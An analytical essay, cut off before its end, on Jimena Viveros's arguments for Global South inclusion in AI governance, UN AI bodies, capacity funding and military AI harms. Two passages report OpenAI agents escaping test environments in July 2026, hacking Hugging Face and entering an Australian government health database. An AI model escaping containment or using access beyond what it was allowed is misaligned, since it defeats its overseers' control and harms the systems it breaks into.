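# Jimena Viveros on the Global South and Latin America in AI governance

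## Viveros's case for including developing countries and building their capacity

Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez is a Mexican international lawyer who works on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the laws, standards and institutions through which governments and companies try to steer the technology. She argues that a global system of AI governance cannot be legitimate or workable unless developing countries help shape it. The developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania are collectively called the Global South. Whether they have enough in common to count as one group is disputed, which matters to her case because much of her remedy depends on their acting together.

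### Her career and the UN Advisory Body

Viveros came to AI from the international courts. According to *Jimena Viveros*, a profile from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, she has worked at the International Criminal Court, the UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the UN mission that verified the disarmament of the FARC guerrillas in Colombia. In Mexico she held senior posts in the security ministry and the federal tax prosecutor's office and, according to the OECD's *Jimena Viveros* page, was chief of staff and head legal adviser to Justice Loretta Ortiz at the Supreme Court. She now runs IQuilibriumAI, a consultancy on AI in security, humanitarian and environmental work, and presides over the HumAIne Foundation, a non-profit that works on the same problems for people who cannot afford a consultant.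 She also sits on an international commission on military AI.

In October 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, appointed her to his High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of experts whose task was to propose how the world should govern the technology. She was its co-lead for peace and security. As she recalled in Carnegie Council's *Empowerment, Ownership, & Agency* (2025), a podcast interview from June 2025, the members came from every region and many disciplines, half of them were women, and they wrote an interim and a final report in less than a year. The final report, of September 2024, contains seven recommendations:

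- an international scientific panel on AI, to give governments a common understanding of the technology
- a policy dialogue on AI governance
- an AI standards exchange, where the bodies that write technical standards would compare and align them
- a capacity development network, to link centres that train officials and researchers
- a global fund for AI, to pay for a basic level of capacity in countries that have none
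- a global AI data framework, with common principles for the data that AI systems learn from
- a small AI office inside the UN

Viveros overstated the outcome when she told the podcast's host that the Summit of the Future, a UN meeting of the same month, had adopted all seven. On the fund, the Global Digital Compact that came out of the summit contains only a request that Guterres develop "innovative voluntary financing options", according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9* page. She said in the same interview that the panel and the dialogue were still under discussion in June 2025; both now exist. The office she counts as done is the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which dates from 1 January 2025 and, by its own description, covers digital technology in general.

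### The argument for inclusion

Viveros Álvarez makes her case most concisely in *The prerequisite for AI global governance*. The full article is available only to subscribers, but the public abstract outlines the argument. She argues that the power to build and destroy with AI is concentrated in a few hands, while billions of people have no real part in decisions that shape their economies, environment and security. Many of their countries lack infrastructure and have a history of marginalisation, so AI harms them more, through exploitative labour, resource extraction and growing dependence on foreign technology. Because AI crosses borders and has both civilian and military uses, she argues, rules made after the damage come too late.

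In the Carnegie Council interview, she said that the race to build AI needs minerals and water, much of which the Global South supplies, and that the rush for minerals feeds armed conflicts. She described a move from blood diamonds to "blood chips". She also objected that developers train their models on text and images that leave out many of the South's languages and cultures, and even whole regions. She thinks this leads to more bias and discrimination against people who had no part in making the system.

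She concludes from this that inclusion is both a moral duty and a practical necessity. The moral claim is stronger because it would hold even if inclusion didn't improve the rules. It draws on the old democratic idea that people should have some say in decisions that affect them.

In an interview with Ula Rutkowska, a researcher at Apolitical, a network for public officials, Viveros said that people everywhere ask her what "safe AI" means for them: what they must do, what rights they have and how they can protect their community. The answer might be clear-cut in Switzerland, she said, but Mexico, Zimbabwe and Vanuatu start from quite different positions. She complained that the people who write global principles and benchmarks take little account of these differences and generally treat the Global South as "a token". In *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*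 (2025), a report to the United Nations General Assembly, Secretary-General António Guterres noted that 59 per cent of member states had no national AI strategy in 2024, including 84 per cent of the least developed countries. A global rule that assumes a regulator with a plan and a staff will go unenforced in most of those places.

Still, how much AI governance needs the Global South depends on the problem. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable systems, and a bargain between those two governments could settle much of how they build them. In September 2026 the two governments had a narrow deal on AI incidents, which took shape alongside the UN's universal talks, according to Joris de Mooij's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026). Viveros can reply that AI spreads after its makers release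 it, so a deal among the makers does not reach every place where people use or misuse it. That reply is good for misuse, labour conditions and data, but weaker for how carefully a laboratory in California trains its next model.

Viveros also makes an economic argument, for listeners who are not persuaded by the moral one. She argues that as an economy draws more people into work, the countries and communities of the Global South gain more and can take part in world trade more effectively, so investment there should pay off in the long run. She gave no estimate. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, describe how AI could instead reduce these countries' export earnings. Cheap labour has long been the main advantage of many poor countries in world trade, but if AI can do the work of a call centre or an IT help desk, companies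 in rich countries have a reason to bring that work home and automate it. Drawing more people into work helps less when the price of their work is falling. Viveros's argument therefore also needs to assume that people in the Global South will build and own AI systems as well as compete with them. She does hold this view, and told Rutkowska that the Global South remains largely a consumer of AI and not a producer, which makes it more vulnerable.

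### How many people, and which

In June 2025 Viveros said that the Global South had over 6 billion people, more than 80 per cent of humanity, and that 2.6 billion of them had no steady internet connection and 750 million had no electricity. She described these two groups as a third and a tenth of the world's population, which is about right. As shares of the Global South's 6 billion they are roughly 43 and 12 per cent, so her percentages understate how common these problems are there.

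Guterres used a similar proportion a year later, when he said in a Shanghai speech on 17 July 2026 that one-third of humanity was still offline, as Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports. This is a round number from a speech rather than a new count, and being offline is a stricter condition than lacking a steady connection. Still, it suggests that the rough proportion Viveros used was not out of date.

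The figure of 6 billion holds only if the Global South includes China. Abungu and colleagues exclude China, Hong Kong, Macau and Singapore, which lowers the population to around 5 billion. The difference would matter little if Viveros were only describing need, but she also wants the Global South to build a common identity and "stick together" against the powers that dominate AI. Her interviewer had just named those powers as the United States and China, and China cannot easily belong to the Global South while also being one of the powers it is meant to resist.

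### What poor countries lack

Viveros lists shortages of electricity, infrastructure, computing power, representative data and skills. There is little disagreement about these. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs' summary of the July 2026 intergovernmental meeting in Geneva, gives nearly the same list and adds that countries need "capacity, not access alone". The UN Office for South-South Cooperation's *Anchoring South-South and triangular cooperation in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) also notes that trained specialists emigrate and that AI is already hurting the outsourcing industry.

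Guterres's 2025 report is more exact about what a country needs and in what order, setting out five tiers. At tier 0, connections are unreliable, power is unstable, usable data is scarce and almost nobody in government has the expertise. A tier 1 country runs pilot projects in health or farming on modest university or government computers. By tier 2 it has something like a national data centre and a few start-ups, and at tier 3 it uses AI widely across the economy. Only tier 4 countries develop foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that others adapt.

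To leave tier 0, a country needs a "minimum irreducible" capacity, in the report's words: enough skills, computing power, data and ready-made models to run trials, together with a national strategy and working ties abroad. It does not need to train its own large model, since adapting an open one costs far less. But one of the report's findings complicates Viveros's economic argument. In tiers 0 and 1, risk-adjusted returns on capital are often too low to attract enough private money, even though investment there may well benefit the world in the long run. That leaves aid, philanthropy and the country's own taxes to fund it.

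### The peer network

Viveros's own remedy largely bypasses all three. Her foundation created the Global South Synergies and Resilience Platform, a free network for students, researchers, start-ups and entrepreneurs in developing countries. She has in mind self-taught people who did not go to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and want to fix something in their daily lives. When one community finds a solution, others with the same problem can adapt it instead of "reinventing the wheel", as she put it to Rutkowska. She wants 60 per cent of the foundation's work to benefit women, and gives priority to indigenous communities, people with disabilities and the elderly.

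The design aims for independence from governments. Viveros told the Carnegie Council that governments change their priorities and that traditional handouts don't give people ownership of what they receive. Once communities have met their basic needs with tools they control, they can move on to other kinds of innovation.

This is a sensible and inexpensive way to spread know-how. Such a network could bring a program that spots crop disease in Kenya to Bolivia. But most of what Viveros lists as missing is expensive physical infrastructure, such as power lines and data centres, which volunteers cannot supply to one another. She would probably agree, since she calls for top-down and bottom-up efforts together. The platform's design can be judged, but its results cannot, because the accounts of it are her own and there is no independent evidence. She does not give a number of members, name a solution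 that has travelled from one country to another, or point to an outside evaluation in either interview.

### The UN network and the fund

Two of the Advisory Body's recommendations address the same shortages through governments, and they have fared differently. The capacity network opened in Geneva on 5 July 2026 as the Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. Saudi Arabia and Kenya started it based on the Advisory Body's proposal, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). Representatives of 19 countries and organisations signed its framework, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). The network is meant to provide training programmes, open computing infrastructure and knowledge exchange. On 17 July, Guterres said that more than 20 countries had nominated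 centres.

The network is too new to have produced results. Okaz, a Saudi newspaper, reported praise for its progress, but only from its own members. The membership is also an awkward fit with Viveros's hopes. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, which already trains officials from developing countries, was a founding member and helped to coordinate the launch. Such training clearly helps a ministry that has had none, but to someone who wants the Global South to escape technological dependence, it may look like dependence on a different supplier.

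The fund has moved more slowly. In the July 2025 report, Guterres proposed an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, which he estimated would be enough to move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. Governments and foundations would contribute voluntarily, and a steering committee of donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would guide the spending. One of his ideas for raising more is for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion this way would require $10 trillion of transactions at the lower rate or $2 trillion at the higher rate. As a precedent, he cites an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. He specifies that the technology version would be a donation, not a tax, so any company could decline.

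The sum is small compared with other announced funds. An African summit in early 2025 resolved to set up a $60 billion AI fund for Africa alone. But Guterres warned that several such announcements came without a clear source of money, and that even if the African fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere, which a global fund is meant to help, might still get nothing.

In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, Guterres settled on the upper figure of $3 billion, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). In July the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, was still asking for "the establishment of the proposed Global Fund on AI" in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026). That month in Shanghai, Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for the fund.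 The Global Issues report of the speech mentions no donor and no sum pledged. Almost two years after the Advisory Body recommended the fund, governments had a target and a detailed design, but the fund was still a proposal. Viveros's distrust of remedies that depend on governments looks reasonable in that light, although her platform cannot do what the fund is meant to do.

### Present needs and advanced AI

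Viveros's case assumes that the urgent problem is the lack of AI's benefits, and she says so directly. Asked about longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in what people do now, she replied that too many people live in "tomorrow world". She said predictions about artificial general intelligence, systems that match people across most kinds of mental work, might or might not come true, and people who lack the basics might not survive to see it. She also suspects the motives behind the warnings, saying that AI companies promise the apocalypse to win resources for their race.

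Abungu and colleagues, several of whom work with the ILINA Program, a research group on AI safety, also start from poverty but arrive at a different priority. They define highly capable AI as systems that perform economically valuable tasks at or above the human level, and in December 2024 they expected such systems within five to ten years. They argue that these systems would do the most damage where states are weak, and they describe six ways this could happen. Automation would take away poor countries' advantage in labour. Wars would become deadlier. Rulers could cheaply watch and censor everyone in countries where courts and data protection laws offer little resistance. AI systems would manipulate people more easily where trust in technology is high and schooling is short. Foreign models would further marginalize local cultures. Finally, developers might lose control of the systems, leading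 to loss of life and possibly human extinction.

The evidence for the six is uneven. The economic route follows from how these countries earn their income, and the surveillance route follows from what governments already do, such as the monitoring of journalists and activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe that the authors cite. The argument about manipulation has weaker support. It combines surveys in which people in Brazil, India and South Africa express more trust in AI with studies that link less education to belief in misinformation, but none of this research measured whether an AI system manipulates such people more easily. Loss of control endangers everyone, so it gives weak states a reason to care but doesn't show that they would suffer most.

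Since both sides wrote, events have made the risks of "tomorrow" look closer to those of "today". De Mooij, writing for the Center on International Cooperation, reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of their test environments in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database of health statistics. In September, Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, and the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. A government with few security specialists would presumably take longer to notice and repair such a break-in, though these events don't prove that poor countries will fare worst.

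Viveros's wider work is also less dismissive of extreme risk than her podcast remarks. ICRAC lists her 2021 publication *The Ultimate and Perhaps the Last Paradigm Shift – Artificial Intelligence* and an April 2024 article on drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction. Carnegie Council's *Jimena Viveros* page features a November 2025 panel on geopolitics in an era of artificial general intelligence. Her demand for preventive governance also requires planning for harms that have not yet happened. Even in the podcast, she forecast that AI would push people in the Global South out of whole industries, which is close to the first of the six routes.

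The disagreement is mostly about whether capacity-building or safety should come first, and it extends well beyond these authors. When the UN gathered more than 1,500 written submissions for its dialogue in 2026, governments ranked capacity-building highest, while most other groups, including academics, companies and civil society, put safety first, according to Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue*. For a village without electricity, Viveros is plainly right to put capacity first. A ministry faces a less stark choice because some of the same money can serve both purposes. The basic capacity that Guterres wants to fund includes training for legislators and regulators, who would need it to restrain police surveillance or to judge a foreign model before buying it. Such training cannot change how companies abroad build their systems. Abungu and colleagues want everyone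 who cares about the Global South to use whatever leverage they have over that development, and for most of its governments that leverage begins with a seat in the forums where states discuss it.

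## Who is represented in international AI forums, and whether a UN body would help

Viveros wrote in *Why Should the UN “Govern AI for Humanity”* (November 2024) that countries of the Global North predominate in regulating AI. She wrote that states of the Global South "more often than not" have only "a passive observer role", both in building the technology and in making rules for it.

### Seven countries and 118

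Two months earlier, the Advisory Body on which she served had published a count that supports her. In the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the members took seven international initiatives from outside the UN and checked which of the 193 UN member states had joined each one:

- the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20, a group of large economies (2019)
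- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit in Britain (2023)
- the ministerial declaration of the Seoul summit (2024)

Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven initiatives. They make up 3.6 per cent of UN members. Another 118 countries, or 61 per cent, had joined none. Every state in the UN's Western group had joined at least one, but 25 of the 33 states in Latin America and the Caribbean and 48 of the 54 in Africa had joined none.

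The seven countries are the members of the G7, and one of the initiatives was a G7 statement, so no other country could have joined them all. The figure of seven therefore means less than it seems to. The figure of 118 is harder to discount, though it measures endorsement rather than influence. A government that signed a finished text counts the same as one that drafted it, so there may be more than 118 passive observers.

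However, the sample leaves out regional initiatives and UN initiatives such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. Viveros herself lists an African Union strategy, a Santiago declaration on ethical AI in Latin America and a Caribbean declaration on autonomous weapons. Governments in the Global South do write AI rules, but mostly for their own regions. The count supports only a narrower version of her claim, that these governments have had much less part in the rules that cross regions.

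The summits have since become more inclusive. About 60 countries, including China and India, backed the final statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, while the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in the Global South. According to the South Centre, it drew delegations from more than a hundred countries and international organisations, and 92 countries had signed its declaration by March. Only 75 countries had joined any of the seven earlier initiatives, so at least 17 of the Delhi signatories must have been among the 118 that had joined none.

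Including more countries is easier when the text is not binding. The Delhi declaration sets out shared ambitions, and the AI companies that made separate commitments there are to report on their own progress through a voluntary framework. The South Centre warmly praised the summit but still thinks the overall system, with its many forums and overlapping agendas, has marginalized developing countries' priorities.

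### The Scientific Panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who summarise existing research for governments in an annual report and shorter briefs. According to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, the Secretary-General proposes 40 names based on expertise, a range of disciplines, and geographical and gender balance, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Members are unpaid and do not represent their governments. Secretary-General António Guterres chose the first 40 from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*.

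The General Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The other 72 member states did not vote. The United States, which had asked for the recorded vote, voted against and called the panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Paraguay also voted against, but the UN's account of the meeting contains no explanation from its delegation. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine objected to the Russian member, citing his links with Russian institutions, including a management post at a state-owned bank.

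The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists each member's nationality, so each region's share of the seats can be compared with its share of UN membership. Türkiye and Israel count here as part of the Western group, as they do in UN elections.

| UN regional group | Member states | Panel seats | Seats in proportion to membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 8 | 11 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 10 | 11 |
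| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 | 5 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 | 7 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15 | 6 |

Latin America and the Caribbean have 10 per cent of the seats, which is less than their 17 per cent share of UN member states but more than their share of the world's population, about 8 per cent. The region's four members come from Brazil, Chile, Mexico, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The Western group has well over twice its proportional share of seats. The membership is still far more balanced than the G7's, and one of the two co-chairs, the journalist Maria Ressa, is from the Philippines.

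Counting members by nationality also overstates how many work in the Global South. The member from Saint Kitts and Nevis teaches in St. Louis, Missouri, and four of the eight Africans hold posts at universities in Europe or North America. They may know their home countries well, but the panel has fewer people who deal daily with the power cuts and missing data that Viveros describes. Four members work for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce, as many as come from Latin America and the Caribbean.

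In a November 2025 discussion included in Carnegie Council's *Geopolitics in an Era of AGI* (2025), before the UN had chosen the panel's members, Viveros described the panel as a chance for every state to have a say. She also wanted it to include social scientists, international lawyers and people from industry and civil society, because a group of "pure hard scientists" would struggle to make itself understood. The panel came closer to her hopes on region than on profession. Most of the 40 members are computer scientists or engineers. The members also include a philosopher, a former chief economist of an investment fund and a scholar of children's rights, but the UN's short biographies do not describe anyone as a lawyer.

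### The Global Dialogue

In the same discussion, Viveros said the UN panel should collect the evidence and governments at the UN's Global Dialogue should turn it into policy, "hopefully bringing this into some type of binding treaty".

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, it was the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN member states, along with companies, academics, engineers and civil society. The co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Guterres opened the meeting by calling for a global system of governance and controls on autonomous weapons. He also proposed a child safety pledge and a guarantee of access to AI for developing countries, and asked for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030.

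The Dialogue produced a summary by the co-chairs, which does not commit any government to anything. The next session is in New York in May 2027. The Dialogue fully answers the complaint about the 118 countries as far as attendance is concerned. It is much less clear whether any of those countries changed what a government or a company will do, and they have little to influence in a forum that produces only a summary.

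### An agency with powers of enforcement

In her November 2024 article, Viveros called for a central international AI body, a "Guardian", that would do much more than a panel and a regular meeting. It would help write common rules, monitor whether states and companies follow them, verify what they report and enforce the rules. She argued that any form of governance would be moot without "muscle and teeth". The treaty behind the body would require AI to be safe by design, and would control exports and imports to keep unsafe models from reaching governments or armed groups.

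She bases the proposal on existing agencies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is her model for reaching agreement on the science, and the UN's Scientific Panel now does much the same work. Her model for spreading common technical standards comes from the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Maritime Organization. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, where she once worked, interest her because they deal with dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. They promote the peaceful uses while checking for the dangerous ones.

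Her colleagues on the Advisory Body had looked at most of these models and decided not to recommend an agency. They reported that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation, and that states would have to agree on treaty obligations before anyone could enforce them. The report was a majority consensus, so Viveros was free to go further than it did, but its doubts about the comparisons are good ones. Aircraft and ships are well-understood machines, and their civilian uses are fairly easy to separate from their military ones. Nuclear inspectors look for particular materials, much of which states control, and a nuclear weapon is expensive to build and difficult to hide, while an AI weapon need not be either. The chemical weapons treaty is a more encouraging precedent, but states agreed the first limits in 1899 and did not sign the treaty until 1993.

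The comparison with nuclear inspection works better for some kinds of AI than for others. The Advisory Body noted that the most advanced systems were getting more expensive even as older capabilities got cheaper. Inspectors might well find a training project that fills a large data centre, but they would have little chance of finding a criminal gang that runs a downloaded model on a few rented chips. Border controls cannot do much about a file that anyone can copy. Viveros's agency would therefore be most useful against big developers and weakest against criminals and terrorists with open models, which she names as one of the major risks.

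Recent events have strengthened her case about the developers. The Advisory Body thought governments might need an agency if nobody could control or contain some AI systems, and it warned that waiting for the threat to appear might leave too little time to respond. The OpenAI agents' break-out in July 2026 was a failure of containment, although people could trace the agents to their maker.

The agencies Viveros uses as models don't quite put states on an equal footing, as she expects a UN agency for AI to do. The IAEA's board reserves seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, and the aviation, maritime and chemical weapons agencies similarly take industrial weight into account. An AI agency designed this way would almost certainly give the United States and China permanent influence, while Mexico and Kenya competed for rotating seats. Enforcement could be unequal too, because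 the IAEA reports serious violations to the UN Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto.

### Objections to a central body

The American objection rests on sovereignty. At the February 2026 vote, the US representative told the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition this century. There is a serious argument for this position. American voters can remove a government that regulates AI badly, but not an international agency. Most of that agency's members would have no advanced AI industry, so they would lose little if the agency held back the industry elsewhere. And if a rival power signed the rules and secretly broke them, the countries that followed them would fall behind.

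Viveros had anticipated part of this objection. She wrote that some governments want to keep security matters at the national level, but that it is an illusion to think civilian and military AI can be separated when the same system can serve both purposes. She added that the UN Charter makes peace and security one of the UN's central purposes. The Charter point is a strong reply because peace and security comes first on the American list of what the UN should do. It justifies an agency that deals with threats to peace, though not necessarily the general regulator she has in mind. Legal arguments also don't solve the practical problem that a treaty without the United States would leave out many of the leading developers.

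A different approach would leave the task to the few states that can build advanced AI. They have authority over the companies, understand what needs checking, and can reach an agreement without waiting for 193 governments. Viveros's account of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons shows how badly wider negotiations can go, since every decision there needs unanimity and someone always objects. She proposes taking that subject to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, but a majority there cannot oblige a country to join a treaty.

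The Advisory Body accepted that small groups make sense while governments are still experimenting, but thought such groups could defeat their own aims by shutting out countries whose cooperation they later need. Viveros adds that companies can move to wherever the rules suit them. This is a good point about selling and using AI, but a weaker one about training the largest models, because few places have the computing power.

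Other critics like the present variety of institutions. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* calls attempts to consolidate them "premature and ill-suited" to problems this new and complex. When nobody knows which rules work, several organisations can try different ones, and if one fails, the others can continue. The Financial Action Task Force, which the Advisory Body pointed to, offers some support for this because it sets standards against money laundering without a treaty. But its few dozen members write standards that nearly every country has to follow, which is close to what Viveros complains of in AI.

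She objects to the patchwork because its contradictions and gaps give people room to abuse AI. Poor countries have another reason to prefer a single forum, because a small foreign ministry may not have the staff to take part in more than one AI process, while a large one can send specialists to a dozen.

China proposed an alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025 and launched it a year later. Its attraction for a poor country is that a state that builds advanced AI is offering cooperation now, without waiting for the United States to accept a UN treaty. At the February vote, China also asked the Scientific Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Viveros wants the Global South to stand together against the dominant AI powers, which is a reason not to rely on an organisation that one of them leads. But a government that needs computing power this year may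 reasonably decide to deal with the problem of dependence later.

### Whether the Global South can speak as one

Some of the doubts come from the South itself. *Governance Gaps* (2025), from the Brazilian think tank Igarapé Institute, warns that AI could concentrate power in a few countries and companies. If that happens, a seat at the UN could be mostly symbolic, because whoever owns the chips and models would make the decisions that matter. Viveros largely agrees. In November 2025 she asked for a "meaningful seat at the table", but she did not say how to tell one from a symbolic seat. A reasonable test would be whether a government can point to a rule that changed because of something it said, but the UN institutions are too new for anyone to apply it.

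These countries also probably want different things. At the February vote, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, and regretted that anyone had called a vote. Paraguay and Tunisia belong to the bloc, but Paraguay voted against the panel and Tunisia abstained. The members' interests in AI differ even more than their votes. India has its own large language models and an industry to protect, while a country without reliable electricity has neither. Both can support more training and computing power for developing countries, and the bloc's statements focus on demands like these. Members would find it much harder to agree on limits for companies that some of them own, or on surveillance systems that some of them use.

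Viveros recognises the variety and proposes a common framework that each country adapts to its own conditions. That could work for standards and training, but it is less suited to the firm prohibitions she also wants, which lose their purpose if each government can adapt them.

### The agency and the grassroots

Viveros's distrust of governments shaped her foundation's network, but the agency she proposes would depend on them for almost everything. They would have to ratify the treaty, pay the staff and admit the inspectors, and keep supporting the agency after every election. If governments are unreliable sponsors of a village's AI project because their priorities change, they are hardly more reliable as guarantors of a global treaty.

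In November 2025, months after describing the network, Viveros again called for binding global rules. The two ideas are compatible, since global rules can restrain dangerous uses of AI while local networks spread useful ones. But governments hold the seats at the UN, and they may not speak for the people her foundation most wants to reach. Civil society groups could sit alongside governments at the Dialogue in Geneva, whereas only states would vote in a treaty agency modelled on the IAEA.

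## Military and security harms in developing countries

The agency that Viveros wants would deal with AI above all as a threat to peace and security, and she thinks developing countries are more exposed to that threat than rich ones. She makes the argument in pieces, across several articles and interviews. It has four parts:

- armed forces and other groups try out AI systems in real conflicts, without legal or safety checks
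- criminals and terrorists can use models that anyone can download
- the rush for the minerals in AI hardware feeds armed conflict
- weak institutions leave victims without a remedy

The points about minerals and institutions are mostly about developing countries. The other two describe things that could happen anywhere, so they support a claim about unequal risk only if developing countries suffer more from them or can do less about them.

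Viveros also helped draft *Responsible by Design* (2025), a major report on the subject by the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM). The Dutch foreign ministry launched the 18-member commission in 2023. It ended its work with that report in September 2025, according to HCSS, the think tank in The Hague that ran its secretariat.

### How targeting software can pick the wrong people

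An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system proposes targets or actions to a human, who decides. Diplomats have mostly debated autonomous weapons. In a September 2024 article for the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Viveros Álvarez argued that decision-support systems could affect far more lives, especially in cities.

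Such software compares people and objects with patterns in its training data. If the data cover too narrow a population, Viveros wrote, the system may single out members of an ethnic group or treat every civilian man as a fighter. It might also connect someone to an enemy commander because the two went to the same school. AI also tends to fail on inputs unlike its training data, a problem called brittleness, and such inputs are common in war. The operator is supposed to catch these mistakes, but people short of time tend to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it. Viveros fears that this tendency, known as automation bias, reduces human control to pressing a button.

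She gives the example of an ambulance or school bus that enemy fighters misuse. If they move weapons in one ambulance, the law of war may allow an attack on that vehicle, normally after a warning, but every other ambulance keeps its protection. A system that records the vehicle as hostile relies only on features such as its shape, markings and route to a hospital. Other ambulances share these features, so they start to look like targets too. The operator may see a list of suspect vehicles with no sign that the suspicion comes from a single case.

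Viveros presents this as a possibility. One example would hardly change a model trained on many thousands of vehicles, so the mistake would happen only if the system gave great weight to recent events or an officer wrote the rule in by hand. Soldiers can make the same mistake and start to fear every ambulance after one attack, but an army can apply a faulty model along a whole front rather than at one patrol's checkpoint.

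More direct evidence about the operators comes from +972 Magazine's reporting on Lavender, an Israeli system that listed tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Human Rights Watch cites this reporting in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks that June. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name before a strike and often checked only that the target was male, although they knew that some of the names were wrong. At that speed, one officer could approve 30,000 names in a week of continuous work. Even if the software were right 99 per cent of the time, 300 of those names would be mistakes. The details are uncertain because the account depends on what officers told one magazine, but it closely matches the behaviour Viveros describes.

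Automation bias affects operators from any country, but unrepresentative data is a problem more specific to the Global South, because the people under attack may differ most from the people in the data. Human Rights Watch warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another, and notes that Ukraine opened its battlefield data to allies' AI models in March 2026. A model trained on tank and trench warfare in eastern Europe would probably perform poorly in a guerrilla war in Colombia, where fighters and farmers can look alike.

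### Wars as testing grounds

Viveros told Rutkowska that "all sorts of actors" field-test AI weapons and decision-support systems that comply with neither the law of war nor basic technical safety standards. Human Rights Watch likewise concluded that the battlefield has become a testing ground. Engineers struggle to prove in advance how a system based on probabilities will behave, and simulations show only some of its behavior, so armies learn how it behaves by using it.

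The briefing cites uses of military AI in Gaza, Ukraine, Iran and Libya. In the air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, US forces reportedly used Palantir's Maven Smart System, combined with Anthropic's Claude, to identify priority targets and help choose munitions. Some critics blamed over-reliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths. In Libya, forces allied with the government reportedly used the Kargu-2, a drone that can attack autonomously.

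Three of these four places are in the Global South, which fits Viveros's claim. Britain's choice of test site also fits. It took only about four months to get a prototype targeting system from contract to deployment, but it tested the system in a NATO exercise in Estonia, not in combat. Ukraine doesn't fit, since it is in Europe and both sides there use AI-enabled weapons. Exposure to testing seems to depend more on whether a country is at war than on whether it is poor. A developing country at peace has little to fear from such testing, and none of the four conflicts is in Latin America.

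### Criminal groups and drones

Viveros worries about criminals and terrorists using open models, and GC REAIM agreed that such models are hard to control. It reported that states and non-state groups already combine AI with commercial manufacturing to make cheap, precision-guided attack drones, which are used on battlefields "from Ukraine to Gaza".

Criminal groups in Mexico and armed groups in Colombia attack with cheap commercial drones that carry explosives. A person generally flies these drones by remote control, watches the video feed and chooses the target. The drones are a serious threat even without machine learning. A rise in drone attacks is therefore not evidence about AI unless investigators also know how the drones found their targets.

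Security forces can stop many remote-controlled drones by jamming their radio signal, but AI can let a drone keep operating without it. GC REAIM lists a Russian model, the V2U, that can still find targets after it loses contact with its operator. A cartel with similar drones could get past jammers and would need fewer skilled pilots. Such drones usually use a small image-recognition program, unlike the large models behind chatbots. Free programs of that kind have existed for years, so limits on the most advanced AI would do little to keep them from criminals.

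Apart from the reported case in Libya, the AI-enabled weapons that Human Rights Watch names belong to the forces of Ukraine, Russia and Israel. GC REAIM's clearest example of a military use for an open model also involves a state. Researchers at a Chinese military academy built an intelligence tool, ChatBIT, on Meta's Llama. For Latin America, Viveros's warning is still a forecast, but a reasonable one, because the groups already have drones and money, and many of the police forces they face are poorly equipped.

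### "Blood chips"

Blood diamonds were stones that rebels sold to pay for wars. "Blood chips" is a fair comparison only if armed groups profit from minerals used in AI hardware and AI demand for them makes the fighting worse.

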